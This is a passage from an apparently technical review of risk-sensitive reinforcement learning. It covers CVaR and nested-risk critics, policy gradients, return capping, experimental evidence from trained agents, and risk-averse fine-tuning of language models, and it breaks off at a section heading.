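A critic is a learned value estimate that guides or judges a policy. Most critics use temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves the current state's estimate slightly towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Köse and Ruszczyński prove that a nested-risk version with linear features converges with probability 1 if γ√(1 + κ) < 1, the policy keeps visiting every state, and the estimates of one-step risk are unbiased. A multi-step version, which also corrects the estimates of states visited earlier, needs γ(1 + κ) < 1 and converges to a different solution.

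These conditions suit mild risk measures better than CVaR. One such measure is mean–semideviation, which subtracts from the average a fraction of the average shortfall below it. κ is at most that fraction, so any fraction up to 0.23 meets the condition for the basic method at γ = 0.9, and any fraction up to 0.02 meets it at γ = 0.99. Köse and Ruszczyński also ran their methods on a transportation problem with about 10⁴²⁷ states, too many to store in a table.

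Unbiased estimates of the one-step risk are hard to obtain, because a single sampled next state contains no information about risk. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2026, revised November 2026) avoids this problem by defining the risk measure as the expected value of the worst of N sampled next states. The worst value in any one sample of N is then an unbiased estimate of the risk. For example, if the next state is worth 0 or −10 with equal probability, the average is −5, and the expected worst of two draws is −7.5.

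They prove that the regret of their linear method over K runs of H steps is at most proportional to

d^(3/2) · H · N^(H−1) · √K

apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. The average regret per run therefore goes to zero. However, N^(H−1) is 512 for ten steps with N = 2 and about 6 × 10²⁹ for a hundred steps. The reason is presumably the same compounding as in nested CVaR, since taking the worst of N draws can multiply the weight of a rare outcome by up to N at every step. The proof also requires a simulator that can draw several next states from the same situation, and it assumes that the risk of every action is a known mixture of d unknown basic risk measures.

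Ruszczyński and Zhang also describe how to get unbiased estimates for nested CVaR from single samples. The agent chooses a threshold s along with its action, and the program records r + s − (s − V)₊/α, where V is the estimated value of the next state. The best threshold gives the CVaR, by Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. The estimates are noisy because, at α = 0.05, the program multiplies every shortfall of V below s by 20.

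For entropic risk, Jonnalagadda and colleagues replace the logarithm of an average, which is hard to estimate from samples, with a lower bound that contains only ordinary averages. Their critic learns its value weights and a model of the next state together. If the training loss includes a large enough penalty on the size of the weights, the critic converges to the single minimum of that loss, and its mean squared distance from the minimum shrinks roughly as 1/t after t updates.

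That minimum differs from the entropic value. Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that when the learned model is perfect, their critic does ordinary TD learning on a modified reward, which subtracts a term for the entropy, or unpredictability, of the next state. The critic stores β times the value, and β is negative for a risk-averse agent, so the subtraction raises the value when risk aversion should lower it. In the example with 0 or −10, the entropic value at β = −1 is −9.3, but the critic with a perfect model gives −4.3, higher than the average of −5. They bound this bias, but the bound grows with the unpredictability of the environment and with 1/(1 − γ).

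When the policy is fixed, return distributions with linear features are easier to learn than any of these nested values. *Finite Sample Analysis of Distributional TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Peng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of each atom as a linear function of the features. It measures the Cramér distance in each state and takes the root mean square over the states that the policy visits. In this distance, the update combined with the projections onto the atoms and the features is a contraction with factor √γ. The update contains no risk measure, so there is no adversary and no factor of 1/α.

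They also find that learning the distribution takes about as many samples as learning the average with linear TD, regardless of the number of atoms. Earlier versions of the algorithm converged more slowly as atoms were added.

Two features of this result limit its use for CVaR. The error is an average over visited states, so a state that the policy visits once in 10,000 steps can have an error 100 times the average. A linear model can also produce negative probabilities. Suppose it gives the lottery from the first section probabilities of −0.01 for −100, 0.11 for 0 and 0.90 for 10. These add up to 1, but the threshold formula gives a CVaR of 20 at α = 0.05, although the lottery never pays more than 10.

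### How much of the tail a network represents

A network that stores N quantiles of the return spreads them evenly over the whole distribution, with the lowest at level 1/(2N), so few of them describe the tail.

| Number of quantiles N | Lowest level | Quantiles below α = 0.05 | Quantiles below α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.016 | 2 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.0025 | 10 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 50 | 10 |

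With 200 quantiles, a catastrophe with a probability below 1 in 400 can disappear from the estimate completely. The CVaR at α = 0.01 is the average of just two of the network's outputs, both of which it has to learn from rare events. If the training loss counts all quantiles equally, those two outputs make up only 1 per cent of it, so the network can fit the data well overall while getting the tail wrong.

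Dabney and colleagues' network takes the quantile level as an input, so it can estimate arbitrarily low quantiles, but it still has little data about them. At level 0.001, only one sampled return in a thousand should fall below the correct estimate. Until the training data includes several such returns, the network's estimate at that level is mostly an extrapolation from higher levels.

Theory is far from settling the matter. Even with perfect features, Peng and colleagues' bound allows a W₁ approximation error of up to 1/√(K(1 − γ)³) with K + 1 atoms. For 51 atoms and γ = 0.9 this is 4.5, on returns between 0 and 10. CVaR can magnify the error by 1/α, so guaranteeing a CVaR error of at most 1 at α = 0.05 would take about 400,000 atoms under this bound. For a table, the more direct argument given earlier needs only 1,001, so the bound is probably very loose.

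As in the stop-or-continue problem, small learning steps can average out a target that never settles, so the estimate looks flat while the agent's actions keep switching. To detect this, an engineer has to record both the estimates and how often the greedy actions change.

The same averaging doesn't prevent the divergence in the two-state example, where every target pushes the weight in the same direction.

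### Policy gradients for CVaR

A policy gradient method represents the policy with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a network that outputs the probability of each action. It runs the policy many times, estimates how a small change in θ would affect the objective, and moves θ in the direction that improves the objective. The basic method for static CVaR uses no value estimate or Bellman update, so it does not rely on contraction.

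Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, derive the gradient for a whole class of risk measures that includes CVaR. With N sampled runs, the estimate for CVaR is

(1/(αN)) · Σ (R − VaR) · ∇ log P(actions in the run)

The sum covers only runs whose return R is at or below the VaR, and P(actions in the run) is the probability that the policy would choose those actions in the states that occurred. Since R − VaR is never positive for these runs, each step makes the actions in the worst runs less likely, especially in the runs furthest below the VaR.

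Gradient ascent can be expected to find at best a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Tamar and colleagues call this a "more modest goal", because the CVaR of a policy can depend on θ in complicated ways. For CVaR, this difficulty arises even with a single decision.

The iterative threshold search fails on a choice, at α = 0.5, between a sure 0 and a gamble that returns −1 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise. If the agent gambles with probability θ below 0.56, at least half of all runs return 0 or less, so the tail contains none of the 10s and the CVaR is −0.2θ. For larger θ, the CVaR is 17.8θ − 10. An agent that starts at θ = 0.5 and follows the gradient therefore learns to stop gambling and ends with a CVaR of 0, while one that starts at 0.6 learns to gamble every time and ends with a CVaR of 7.8.

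This shape is typical. When the agent mixes two fixed options, Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression is a straight line in θ for each fixed threshold. CVaR is the maximum of these lines over all thresholds, so it is convex in θ. Its highest points are at the ends, and the agent may climb towards the lower end. An average is a single straight line, so climbing it always leads to the better option.

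### Discarded runs and blindness to success

Runs above the VaR contribute nothing to the gradient. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this discards 95 per cent of the runs at α = 0.05. A training step that needs 100 useful runs must therefore sample 2,000, or 10,000 at α = 0.01.

The discarded runs may also be the ones the agent most needs to learn from. In the example, the successful gambles return 10 and lie outside the tail, so the agent learns only from the failures. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this "blindness to success". A run that ends well adds nothing to the gradient, whether it ended well because of luck or because the agent acted well.

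Sometimes the gradient vanishes. Suppose an agent in a maze receives 1 if it finds the exit and 0 otherwise. As long as more than 5 per cent of runs fail, every return in the tail at α = 0.05 is 0 and so is the VaR, which makes every R − VaR term in the sum zero. The agent must already succeed in more than 95 per cent of runs before the gradient becomes nonzero, so this gradient can't train it from scratch.

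*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* proposes sampling difficult training conditions more often, which puts more runs in the tail, and starting with the plain average before gradually lowering α to the target. Starting with the average solves the problem in the example, because the agent first learns to gamble every time and then has no reason to stop. The sampling requires some control over the training conditions, which an engineer may have in a simulator but not with a physical robot.

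Lowering α gradually can also lead to the wrong policy. Mead and colleagues warn that the agent may get stuck at the risk-neutral optimum. If the sure 0 in the example is replaced with a sure 8.5, the agent first learns to gamble, because the gamble has the higher average, 8.9. At α = 0.5 the sure 8.5 is better, since the gamble's CVaR is only 7.8. But near θ = 1 the policy's CVaR is 7 + 0.8θ, which rises with θ, so the agent keeps gambling. The CVaR falls if the agent gambles slightly less often because an occasional 8.5 usually replaces a 10, and this lowers the average of the worst half of runs more than avoiding losses raises it.

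### Capping returns

Mead and colleagues propose keeping all the runs but capping each return R at C, so that the agent maximises the average of min(R, C). They prove that if C equals the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, any policy that maximises this average also has the best CVaR. The worst fraction α of runs contributes at most α times the best CVaR to the average, and the rest contribute at most (1 − α)C. The policy with the best CVaR reaches both limits, so any other policy that maximises the average must reach them too.

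The method is closely related to the budget method, because min(R, C) is C minus the shortfall below C. Mead and colleagues also split the capped return into step rewards, each equal to the increase in the capped running total at that step. Without discounting, these are the same adjusted rewards that Muni and colleagues use. A fixed cap therefore turns the task into an ordinary problem of maximizing an average, and the program can use a standard critic to work out which actions contributed to a result.

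In practice, nobody knows the VaR of the best policy in advance. Mead and colleagues estimate it from the current policy, moving the cap a little towards the latest VaR after each training step. This reintroduces the problem with the threshold search. For example, when the alternative is a sure 0 and the agent gambles half the time, the VaR is 0. With a cap of 0, a successful gamble is worth no more than the sure option, so the agent stops gambling.

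To prevent this, the procedure for finding the cap uses a minimum slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. In this example, any cap above 0.11 makes the gamble attractive. But a minimum cannot correct a cap that is too high. Suppose the alternative is a sure 8.5 and the agent already gambles every time. The VaR is then 10, and with a cap of 10 the gamble averages 8.9, so the agent keeps gambling. With the correct cap of 8.5, the gamble would average only 7.55. The proof holds for the correct cap, but there is no guarantee that the procedure will find it.

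### Memory, critics and measurement

A policy gradient method can only find policies that its network can represent. Muni and colleagues note that most such methods for CVaR search only memoryless policies. In the two-step problem from the first section, the best memoryless policy has a CVaR of 2.33, while a policy that uses the first reward reaches 2.67. Mead and colleagues avoid this limit by giving the network the sum of past rewards as an extra input. This requires no grid of budgets, but the network still has to learn how to act after totals it has rarely seen.

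For nested risk, Tamar and colleagues combine a policy gradient with a critic. The gradient depends on the values of later states, which the critic estimates with linear features. They prove that with unlimited samples, the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the critic's largest error in any state. More data cannot remove errors caused by the features, and the critic's convergence still depends on a condition like the one for projected updates. Their method also needs repeated samples of the next state from a simulator.

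The basic method for static CVaR has a safety advantage because it can measure the policy's CVaR from complete runs instead of relying on a critic's estimate. The measurement applies to the policy that produced those runs, so it is clear which later actions it assumes.

The sample estimate of CVaR is still slightly optimistic on average, because it uses the threshold that gives the highest value on that sample. Suppose a run returns −100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so that the CVaR at α = 0.05 is −20. With 20 runs, the estimate is the single worst return, which averages −18.2. In 82 per cent of such samples, no run returns −100 and the estimate is 0.

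## What trained agents show

The failures described so far come from problems small enough to solve by hand and designed to break the updates. Experiments with trained agents show some of the same failures, often in a milder form. In these experiments, a neural network's estimate of the tail can also be badly wrong for the policy the agent follows, a problem the tabular proofs leave out.

A cautious agent can score badly on its own risk measure for three reasons:

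- It may have the wrong objective, as with the CVaR-greedy update. More data cannot fix that.
- Its learning may be unstable, so that the estimates do not match the policy. Such errors tend to differ from one training run to the next.
- Its data may contain too few runs from the tail. In that case the fault should shrink with more runs or a larger α.

Telling these apart requires a task with a known best policy or a direct check of the critic against fresh runs. Most published comparisons have neither.

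### Tasks with a known answer

In 2022, Lim and Malik trained agents on a chain of four states, with three decisions per run. At each decision, the agent chooses between two normally distributed rewards, a risky one with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a steadier one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

The best memoryless policy always takes the risky reward if α is above about 0.625, and always takes the steadier one if α is lower. But in the last decision state, the steadier reward has the higher CVaR until α reaches about 0.83. (Those are Lim and Malik's figures. The exact formula for normal distributions puts the two switches at about 0.65 and 0.81.) Between the two switches, the CVaR-greedy update is too cautious. The same formula gives the cost:

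| α | Static CVaR of the CVaR-greedy policy | Static CVaR of the best memoryless policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 1.90 | 2.04 |
| 0.90 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

The loss is at most about 8 per cent, and there is none at the low levels that matter most for safety. Lim and Malik's agent, which tracks a threshold, beat the CVaR-greedy agent at every level they tested. Outside the band from 0.65 to 0.81, the CVaR-greedy rule leads to the best memoryless policy, so any advantage at those levels must come from using past reward or from errors in training.

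In 2023, Zhou and colleagues built a grid where the objective matters more. Each move gives a reward of −2, a blue square always gives 20, and a yellow square gives 100 with probability 0.75 and otherwise nothing. At α = 0.1, a single yellow square has a CVaR of 0, so a blue one looks better. But three yellow squares together have a CVaR of 84, compared with 60 for three blue ones.

The CVaR-greedy agent settled on blue squares. It learned its last moves first and worked backwards, as the theory predicts. Lim and Malik's method found a slightly better route, and Zhou and colleagues' Trajectory Q-Learning found the best one. A CVaR-greedy agent with a table instead of a network also failed on their two-choice problem, so in that case the objective was at fault and not the network. (The returns reported for the grid are harder to follow. A six-move route costs 12 and one blue square pays 20,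 yet Zhou and colleagues describe the CVaR-greedy agent's return as always negative.)

*Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Groom, Darvariu and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a flow critic, which turns random numbers into sample returns through a series of small steps. The versions differed only in how they paired random numbers with target returns during training. One paired them arbitrarily and the other by rank. Pairing by rank gave more accurate distributions, and better decisions when those decisions depended on the tail or on one peak of the distribution. Two critics with the same objective can therefore lead to different decisions because one has learned the distribution less accurately.

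The repaired budget update has done well in the one small test published so far. Muni and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a 4-by-5 grid, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater. The robot moves in an unintended direction a quarter of the time. They ran two versions ten times each, one that knows the probabilities and one that learns from experience, both with 5,000 budget levels. They measured each policy over 10,000 fresh runs, so the tail contains 100 runs even at α = 0.01.

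For small α, both versions had a better CVaR than a risk-neutral policy, and the robot entered fewer craters as α fell. The two versions agreed closely except at α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot switches from a short corridor to a longer, safer route and the learned policies varied more. Near the switch, the two routes have almost the same CVaR, so a small error in the estimates can change the route with little effect on CVaR. Muni and colleagues did not include a CVaR-greedy agent, so their experiment confirms that the repaired update works but doesn't measure how much it improves on the usual method.

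Ávila Pires and colleagues also used a grid, and trained a neural network with the budget as an extra input. The agent visited a high-risk square more often as α rose, which is correct. But some runs returned zero, which is a poor result at every risk level. The objective was correct, so the cause was probably imperfect learning.

### Trading, games and continuous control

In larger tasks nobody knows the best policy, so it is harder to find the cause of a bad score. Lim and Malik's second test was option trading, in which the agent holds an option that pays out if a stock's price falls below its starting level. Each day for up to 100 days, the agent decides whether to exercise it. They fitted a price simulator to ten large Dow Jones stocks from 2005 to 2015, trained three agents per stock and risk level, and tested them on simulated prices and on real prices from 2016 to 2019. Their method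 had a better CVaR than the CVaR-greedy agent on both sets of prices, by a wider margin at low α.

The simulated test is fairly convincing because it used 1,000 runs per agent. The test on real stocks used only ten runs of 100 days per agent, so at α = 0.1 or below, each agent's CVaR is the result of its worst run. The data for the ten stocks also cover the same four years, so a general rise in the market would affect most of them at once.

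Their third test was the Atari game Asterix, with α = 0.25 and γ = 0.99. They trained each type of agent three times for 30 million steps and tested it over 100 games. The CVaR-greedy agent had a lower average return than the risk-neutral one, as a cautious agent can be expected to, but it also had a worse CVaR, the measure it was supposed to improve. Its returns were less spread out, but around a lower average. The threshold method gave the most concentrated returns and, overall, a better CVaR than either of the other agents.

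This is the clearest case of the recipe failing in a game, but the cause is uncertain. The tail contains 25 of the 100 games, so too few test runs is an unlikely explanation. The failure could come from the wrong objective or from slow or unstable learning. Lim and Malik warn that longer training might change the result.

Zhou and colleagues' continuous-control test has a similar problem. They added a random penalty to Mountain-Car, a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. At each step, the car loses c if it uses full power. If it stands still, it loses 2c with probability ¼, or c/2 on average. When c was 0.5 or more, Trajectory Q-Learning did much better than a standard agent that ignores past reward. The standard agent rarely learned to complete the task. When c was 0.25 or less, the difference shrank and both agents found a good policy.

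Zhou and colleagues attribute this result to short-sighted decisions. But an agent that has not yet discovered the top of the hill also gets more reward per step, on average, by standing still, so poor exploration could produce the same result. Their own agent also had a recurrent network that the standard agent lacked. One of the objectives they tested was the plain average, which does not require memory of past reward. A large gap between the two agents under that objective would suggest that the cause is training rather than risk.

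Moghimi and Ku compared their static-risk agent with QR-DQN, a standard risk-neutral agent that stores quantiles, in a simulated market where prices drift back to a long-run level. They set their agent to α = 1, which makes its objective the plain average, and gave each agent 200 quantiles. Their agent had a higher average return and a higher CVaR at every level. Since the two objectives were identical, the gain must have come from something else in the design or training. When a new risk-sensitive method beats an older one, part of the improvement may likewise have nothing to do with risk.

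Soft actor-critic, a common choice for robot-like control, trains a policy and a critic together and rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. *DSAC* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025; first version 2020) adds a quantile critic and lets the policy maximise a risk measure of the learned distribution. The resulting agent scored higher than ordinary soft actor-critic and three other methods on standard simulated control tasks, and the paper also reports good results on risk-sensitive tasks. A high score on a standard task is evidence that the critic ranks actions usefully by average return, but not that the tail of the learned distribution is right.

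### Predicted and measured risk

An engineer can check the tail directly by freezing the policy, restarting the simulator many times from the same state, and comparing the returns with the critic's distribution. Prasad (2026) did this in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* for 33 agents trained on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. The agents included QR-DQN, C51 and Dabney and colleagues' network. Prasad tested each agent in 49 states, running 2,000 simulated futures in each state for each of the two actions with the highest estimated average returns.

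Prasad looked for states where, in the critic's estimates, the two actions involve a trade-off in risk, meaning that neither has the better return at every quantile. The size of the trade-off is the W₁ distance between the two return distributions minus the difference between their averages. It is 1 for a choice between a sure 0 and a coin flip for −1 or 1. It is 0 if one action is better at every quantile, in which case every reasonable risk measure ranks the actions in the same order.

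In the 2 per cent of states with the largest reported trade-offs, 40 to 95 per cent of those trade-offs were larger than the simulated futures could support, depending on the game and the type of agent. None could be confirmed after correcting for the number of tests. The correlation between reported and measured trade-offs was close to zero. In some Breakout states, the critic predicted two wide distributions that crossed, even though the ball was already lost and all 2,000 futures gave identical returns.

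Prasad also asked whether the learned CVaR at least identifies the safer action, in states where the true CVaRs clearly differ. The table gives the share of correct choices at α = 0.1, in the states with the largest reported trade-offs:

| Agent and game | Choosing by learned CVaR | Choosing by learned average |
|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, Breakout | 81% | 44% |
| QR-DQN, Seaquest | 34% | 63% |
| QR-DQN, Asterix | 52% | 48% |
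| C51, Breakout | 65% | 71% |
| C51, Seaquest | 28% | 56% |
| C51, Asterix | 36% | 57% |

Each percentage comes from only 14 to 35 states, so the smaller differences mean little. The contrast between Breakout and Seaquest for QR-DQN is more serious, because following the critic was valuable in one game and worse than ignoring risk in the other. Prasad found nothing in the critic's output that an engineer could use to determine which case applied.

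Several controls narrow down the cause. In a ten-step corridor with gambles of known size, the same kind of agent ranked the trade-offs accurately (correlation 0.92), and choosing by CVaR gave the safer action at least 99 per cent of the time. The test can therefore detect real risk, and the agent can learn clearly visible risk. On MinAtar, the network could fit the true distributions when Prasad trained it on them directly, so it was large enough to represent them.

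The share of false trade-offs stayed above 80 per cent between 0.5 and 3 million training steps, even though the agents' Breakout score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. The false trade-offs also differed between agents trained on the same game from different random seeds. This pattern fits unstable learning, and Prasad attributes it to targets that the network computes from its own estimates while the policy is changing.

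Prasad then trained agents with the CVaR-greedy recipe itself, at α = 0.25. They played well, but between 88 and 98 per cent of their largest reported trade-offs were false. These errors are separate from the problem of the wrong objective, because Prasad compared each critic with the policy its agent actually followed. Fixing either problem would not have fixed the other.

The experiment mostly measured false alarms, because the games contained hardly any real trade-offs between the two leading actions. This is an important limit, since a missed catastrophe is worse for safety than a false alarm.

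Haußmann and Kandemir (2026), in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, study that opposite error. For a critic that stores M equally likely returns, they prove that if a catastrophe has a probability p below 1/(2M), the CVaR error can be at least

(D/2) · (1 − 2pM)

at α = p or at α = 1/M, where D is the width of the range of possible returns. With M = 128 and p = 0.001, that is 37 per cent of the whole range, however much data the critic has seen. In a test with a catastrophe of probability 0.005, their own critic, which learns a continuous density, estimated the probability far better than critics with 128 stored returns.

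On simulated robots, their method produced the most accurate distribution on three of four tasks. Its agents earned about the same returns as agents trained with the other methods, so comparing returns alone would have missed the difference in accuracy.

Checks against simulated futures can go wrong too. Prasad's first attempt copied the simulator together with its random number generator, so every restart replayed the same future and there appeared to be no risk. The second attempt used 200 futures per action. With that few, two samples from the same distribution differ enough to produce an apparent trade-off of 0.07 on average, and of more than about 0.22 in one case in twenty. With a fixed cut-off of 0.05, two thirds of the trade-offs therefore passed as real, but all of those were noise.

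### Where the usual recipe is good enough

The best results for the CVaR-greedy recipe come from Keramati and colleagues, who tested it in 2019 with their optimistic exploration method. In their first task, an agent decides in each of 25 periods whether to replace a machine, and replacing it ends the run. In the last period, replacement costs about 10 with little variation, while keeping the machine costs 8 on average, but the cost varies widely. At α = 0.25, the best policy is to wait until the last period and then replace the machine. The agent quickly reached the best possible CVaR.

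This is because the penalty for waiting is almost zero and hardly varies, so every run reaches the last decision with nearly the same total. The CVaR of what remains then differs from the CVaR of the whole run only by a constant and a discount factor, so both rank the actions in the same order.

The other two tasks simulated medical treatment. For HIV, the agent chose a drug combination every 20 days for 1,000 days. For diabetes, it chose an insulin dose after each of five meals. The diabetes agent was tuned on one simulated patient and tested on three others, with ten training runs each. Optimistic exploration lowered the share of training episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar from 11.2 to 4.2 per cent for one patient, from 2.3 to 1.4 for another, and from 3.3 to 1.7 for the third.

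These tests compare ways of exploring, since the baselines in the medical tasks also chose actions by CVaR. Nobody knows how far the resulting policies were from the best ones. A risk-neutral agent would have been a useful comparison, because if it had reached the same CVaR, aiming for CVaR would have gained nothing. Keramati and colleagues left it out because it pursues a different objective.

Keramati and colleagues argue that memoryless policies typically still achieve a high CVaR, and several of the other results support this. The recipe performs as well as the best memoryless policy at α = 0.05 in Lim and Malik's four-state task, and it loses little performance in Mountain-Car when the penalties are small. It is also simpler than tracking a budget. In the MinAtar games, a budget would not have fixed the errors in the learned distributions.

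However, a CVaR-greedy agent can do worse even when the best policy ignores past reward. This happened in option trading, where the agent receives nothing until it cashes in, so past reward is always zero and the agent needs to know only the price and the date. Some price paths lead to bad outcomes much more often than others, so the worst runs come mainly from certain states, but the recipe applies the same α in every state. This problem didn't arise for the machine because only the decision in one state mattered, and every run reached that state.

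To check whether the recipe is good enough for a particular task, an engineer can train a second agent with the budget as an extra input and the matching objective, then compare the static CVaR of both agents over many fresh runs. If the second agent does no better across several training seeds, using the simpler recipe probably makes little difference to performance, although both agents may still have inaccurate critics.

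## Risk-sensitive training of language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a 500-token answer is formally a sequence of 500 decisions. Developers often improve these models by reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, an automatic checker or a reward model trained on human judgements scores the finished answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the answer is scored as a whole, writing it is close to making a single decision, and most of the convergence failures in earlier sections do not arise. They can still arise when a program estimates risk token by token, or when an agent receives rewards during a long task.

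### One answer, one decision

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, describe the usual decision process. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the text with that token added, so the transition involves no chance, and the reward is zero until the answer ends. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that such assumptions turn the process into a contextual bandit, in which an agent sees a situation, makes one choice and receives one reward. Here the situation is the prompt and the choice is the whole answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also describes this view, and *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) treats every possible answer as one option in a bandit problem.

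Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, needs no Bellman update. It samples several answers to the same prompt, compares each score with the group's average, and raises or lowers the probability of all the tokens in an answer together. A risk-sensitive version can apply CVaR to the scores of finished answers. This version never copies a return distribution from one state to another, so it cannot cycle as the CVaR-greedy update does. The scores also come from answers the current model generated, rather than from a plan that won't be followed later.

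Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a critic that predicts the final score from a partial answer. Critics often bootstrap, meaning they learn from their own later estimates. But *TPPO* (2026) examines a setting with no discounting and full weight on the observed outcome, where the later estimates cancel and the critic learns only from the final score.

If every answer has a fixed score and the model can learn any policy, always giving the highest-scoring answer maximises both the average and CVaR at every level. CVaR makes a difference only because trained models remain random and imperfect, in part because developers keep them close to the original model.

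### CVaR over whole answers

Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, to complete film reviews positively and to continue provocative comments without being toxic. Their method first trains on all sampled answers, then gradually narrows the batch to the worst fraction α. It therefore applies the risk measure to whole answers. The method uses a PPO critic, which may bootstrap, depending on the settings, but the critic's update contains no risk measure.

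On the most negative film-review prompts, the average sentiment score was −1.16 after ordinary training and −0.44 after CVaR training. The standard deviations over three training runs were 0.37 and 0.51, so this difference is uncertain. The results were clearer on the two toxicity tests, where a higher score means less toxicity. Scores rose from 1.69 to 2.06 on one and from 2.56 to 2.83 on the other, with standard deviations below 0.08. These figures are averages over the worst prompts, not the worst answers, so they don't show whether terrible answers to ordinary prompts became rarer.

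Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, calculate CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues instead take the worst answers from a batch of different prompts. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a harmful answer scores −1, any other answer scores 0, and α = 0.05. If 1 per cent of prompts always produce a harmful answer, the average CVaR per prompt is −0.01, but the CVaR of all answers together is −0.2. If every prompt produces a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time, both measures give −0.2.

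Liu and colleagues train one model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the level of caution after training. A second network learns the Rockafellar–Uryasev threshold for each prompt and α. The method does not use a bootstrapped critic. They prove that training converges to a stationary point, but this may not be the best policy, as with other CVaR policy gradients. Their main tests used a model with 70 million parameters. On a test of harmful answers, the average CVaRs over five training runs were as follows.

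| Training | CVaR at α = 0.2 | CVaR at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues' method, α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues' method, α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Liu and colleagues' method, adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training at α = 0.1 gave a better result than training at α = 0.9 even when the test used α = 0.8, so extra caution did not hurt performance on this measure. However, the lowest α used in training was 0.1, which is far above the probability of a rare catastrophe.

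### A penalty that hides the tail

Liu and colleagues' objective has a surprising weakness. They apply CVaR not to the score itself but to the score minus a penalty for departing from the original model:

score − c · log(new probability of the answer / original probability)

Here c sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises the average penalised score gives every answer the same penalised score, so its CVaR equals its average at every risk level α. No policy's CVaR can exceed its average, so this policy also maximises CVaR at every α.

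For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.1, harmful answers score 0, harmless ones score 1, and c = 0.5. The optimal policy lowers the probability of harm to 0.0148. Both kinds of answer then have a penalised score of 0.95, because the formula subtracts from the score of harmless answers, which have become more likely, and adds to the score of harmful ones, which have become less likely. The CVaR of the penalised score is therefore 0.95 at every α. But the CVaR of the original score at α = 0.01 is 0, because the worst 1 per cent of answers are all harmful.

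If training could optimise this objective exactly, the choice of α would make no difference. In practice it can matter because models are limited and training is incomplete. Liu and colleagues test with unpenalised scores, so the penalty does not hide the tail in their results. A developer who wants α to control harm could apply CVaR to the score alone and subtract the average penalty separately.

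### Rare failures and wrong scores

Even with the right objective, a model learns little about avoiding bad answers if they are so rare that most batches contain none. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this by sampling low-scoring answers more often, so that rare failures produce more updates.

Another problem is that, with right-or-wrong scores, the CVaR gradient vanishes for any question that the model gets wrong more than a fraction α of the time, as in the maze example. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds up the scores of several questions and applies a tail-weighted objective to these bundles. If a bundle has five questions and the model answers each correctly half the time, nearly all of the worst fifth of bundles contain either no correct answers or one, so scores within the tail differ again.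 However, all answers in a bundle share the same signal, so the update can make a correct answer less likely because the rest of its bundle was poor. The method uses no critic. Ren and colleagues report better results than GRPO in mathematics, code and tasks with images, but the tail they target consists of difficult questions, not harmful answers.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, apply exponential utility to whole answers, also without a critic. Because there is only one decision, the effect of β does not fade with discounting. They use a positive β, which makes the training risk-seeking, to encourage the model to find unusual solutions to difficult problems. Over six mathematics tests, one 7-billion-parameter model averaged 28.6 per cent correct answers, compared with 26.6 per cent under GRPO. Its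 chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts was 48.3 per cent, compared with 45.3 per cent. But it occasionally made mistakes on some problems that the GRPO model always solved, which would be a bad trade-off in a safety-critical task.

Their formula also allows a negative β, which would make training cautious. If 15 of 16 answers score 1 and one scores 0, GRPO without rescaling gives the bad answer a weight of −0.94, while their formula with β = −2 gives it −2.14. If all 16 answers score 1, every weight is zero, so the model would still learn nothing about failures it never samples.

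Errors in the scores may be harder to detect. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) studies attackers who falsify the human comparisons used to learn rewards, and points out that such errors matter more under CVaR because it gives extra weight to the lower tail.

A reward model can also leave harmful answers out of the tail. Suppose 2 per cent of answers are harmful and should score −10, while the rest should score 0. The reward model gives half of the harmful answers a score of 0 and gives −10 to another 1 per cent of answers that are harmless. The reported CVaR at α = 0.05 is −4, which happens to be correct. Training then removes all the answers that score −10. The reported CVaR rises to 0, but about 1 per cent of answers are still harmful and the true CVaR is about −2. This leaves an evaluation gap of about 2, even though the program used no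 Bellman update.

Some methods train a separate model to score harm and keep the average score below a limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) argues that limiting the average often fails to limit rare, severe harm, and proposes comparing the language model's whole distribution of harm scores with that of the original language model, quantile by quantile. But this comparison also relies on learned scores, so it would miss any harm that the scoring model misses.

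### Critics that estimate risk at every token

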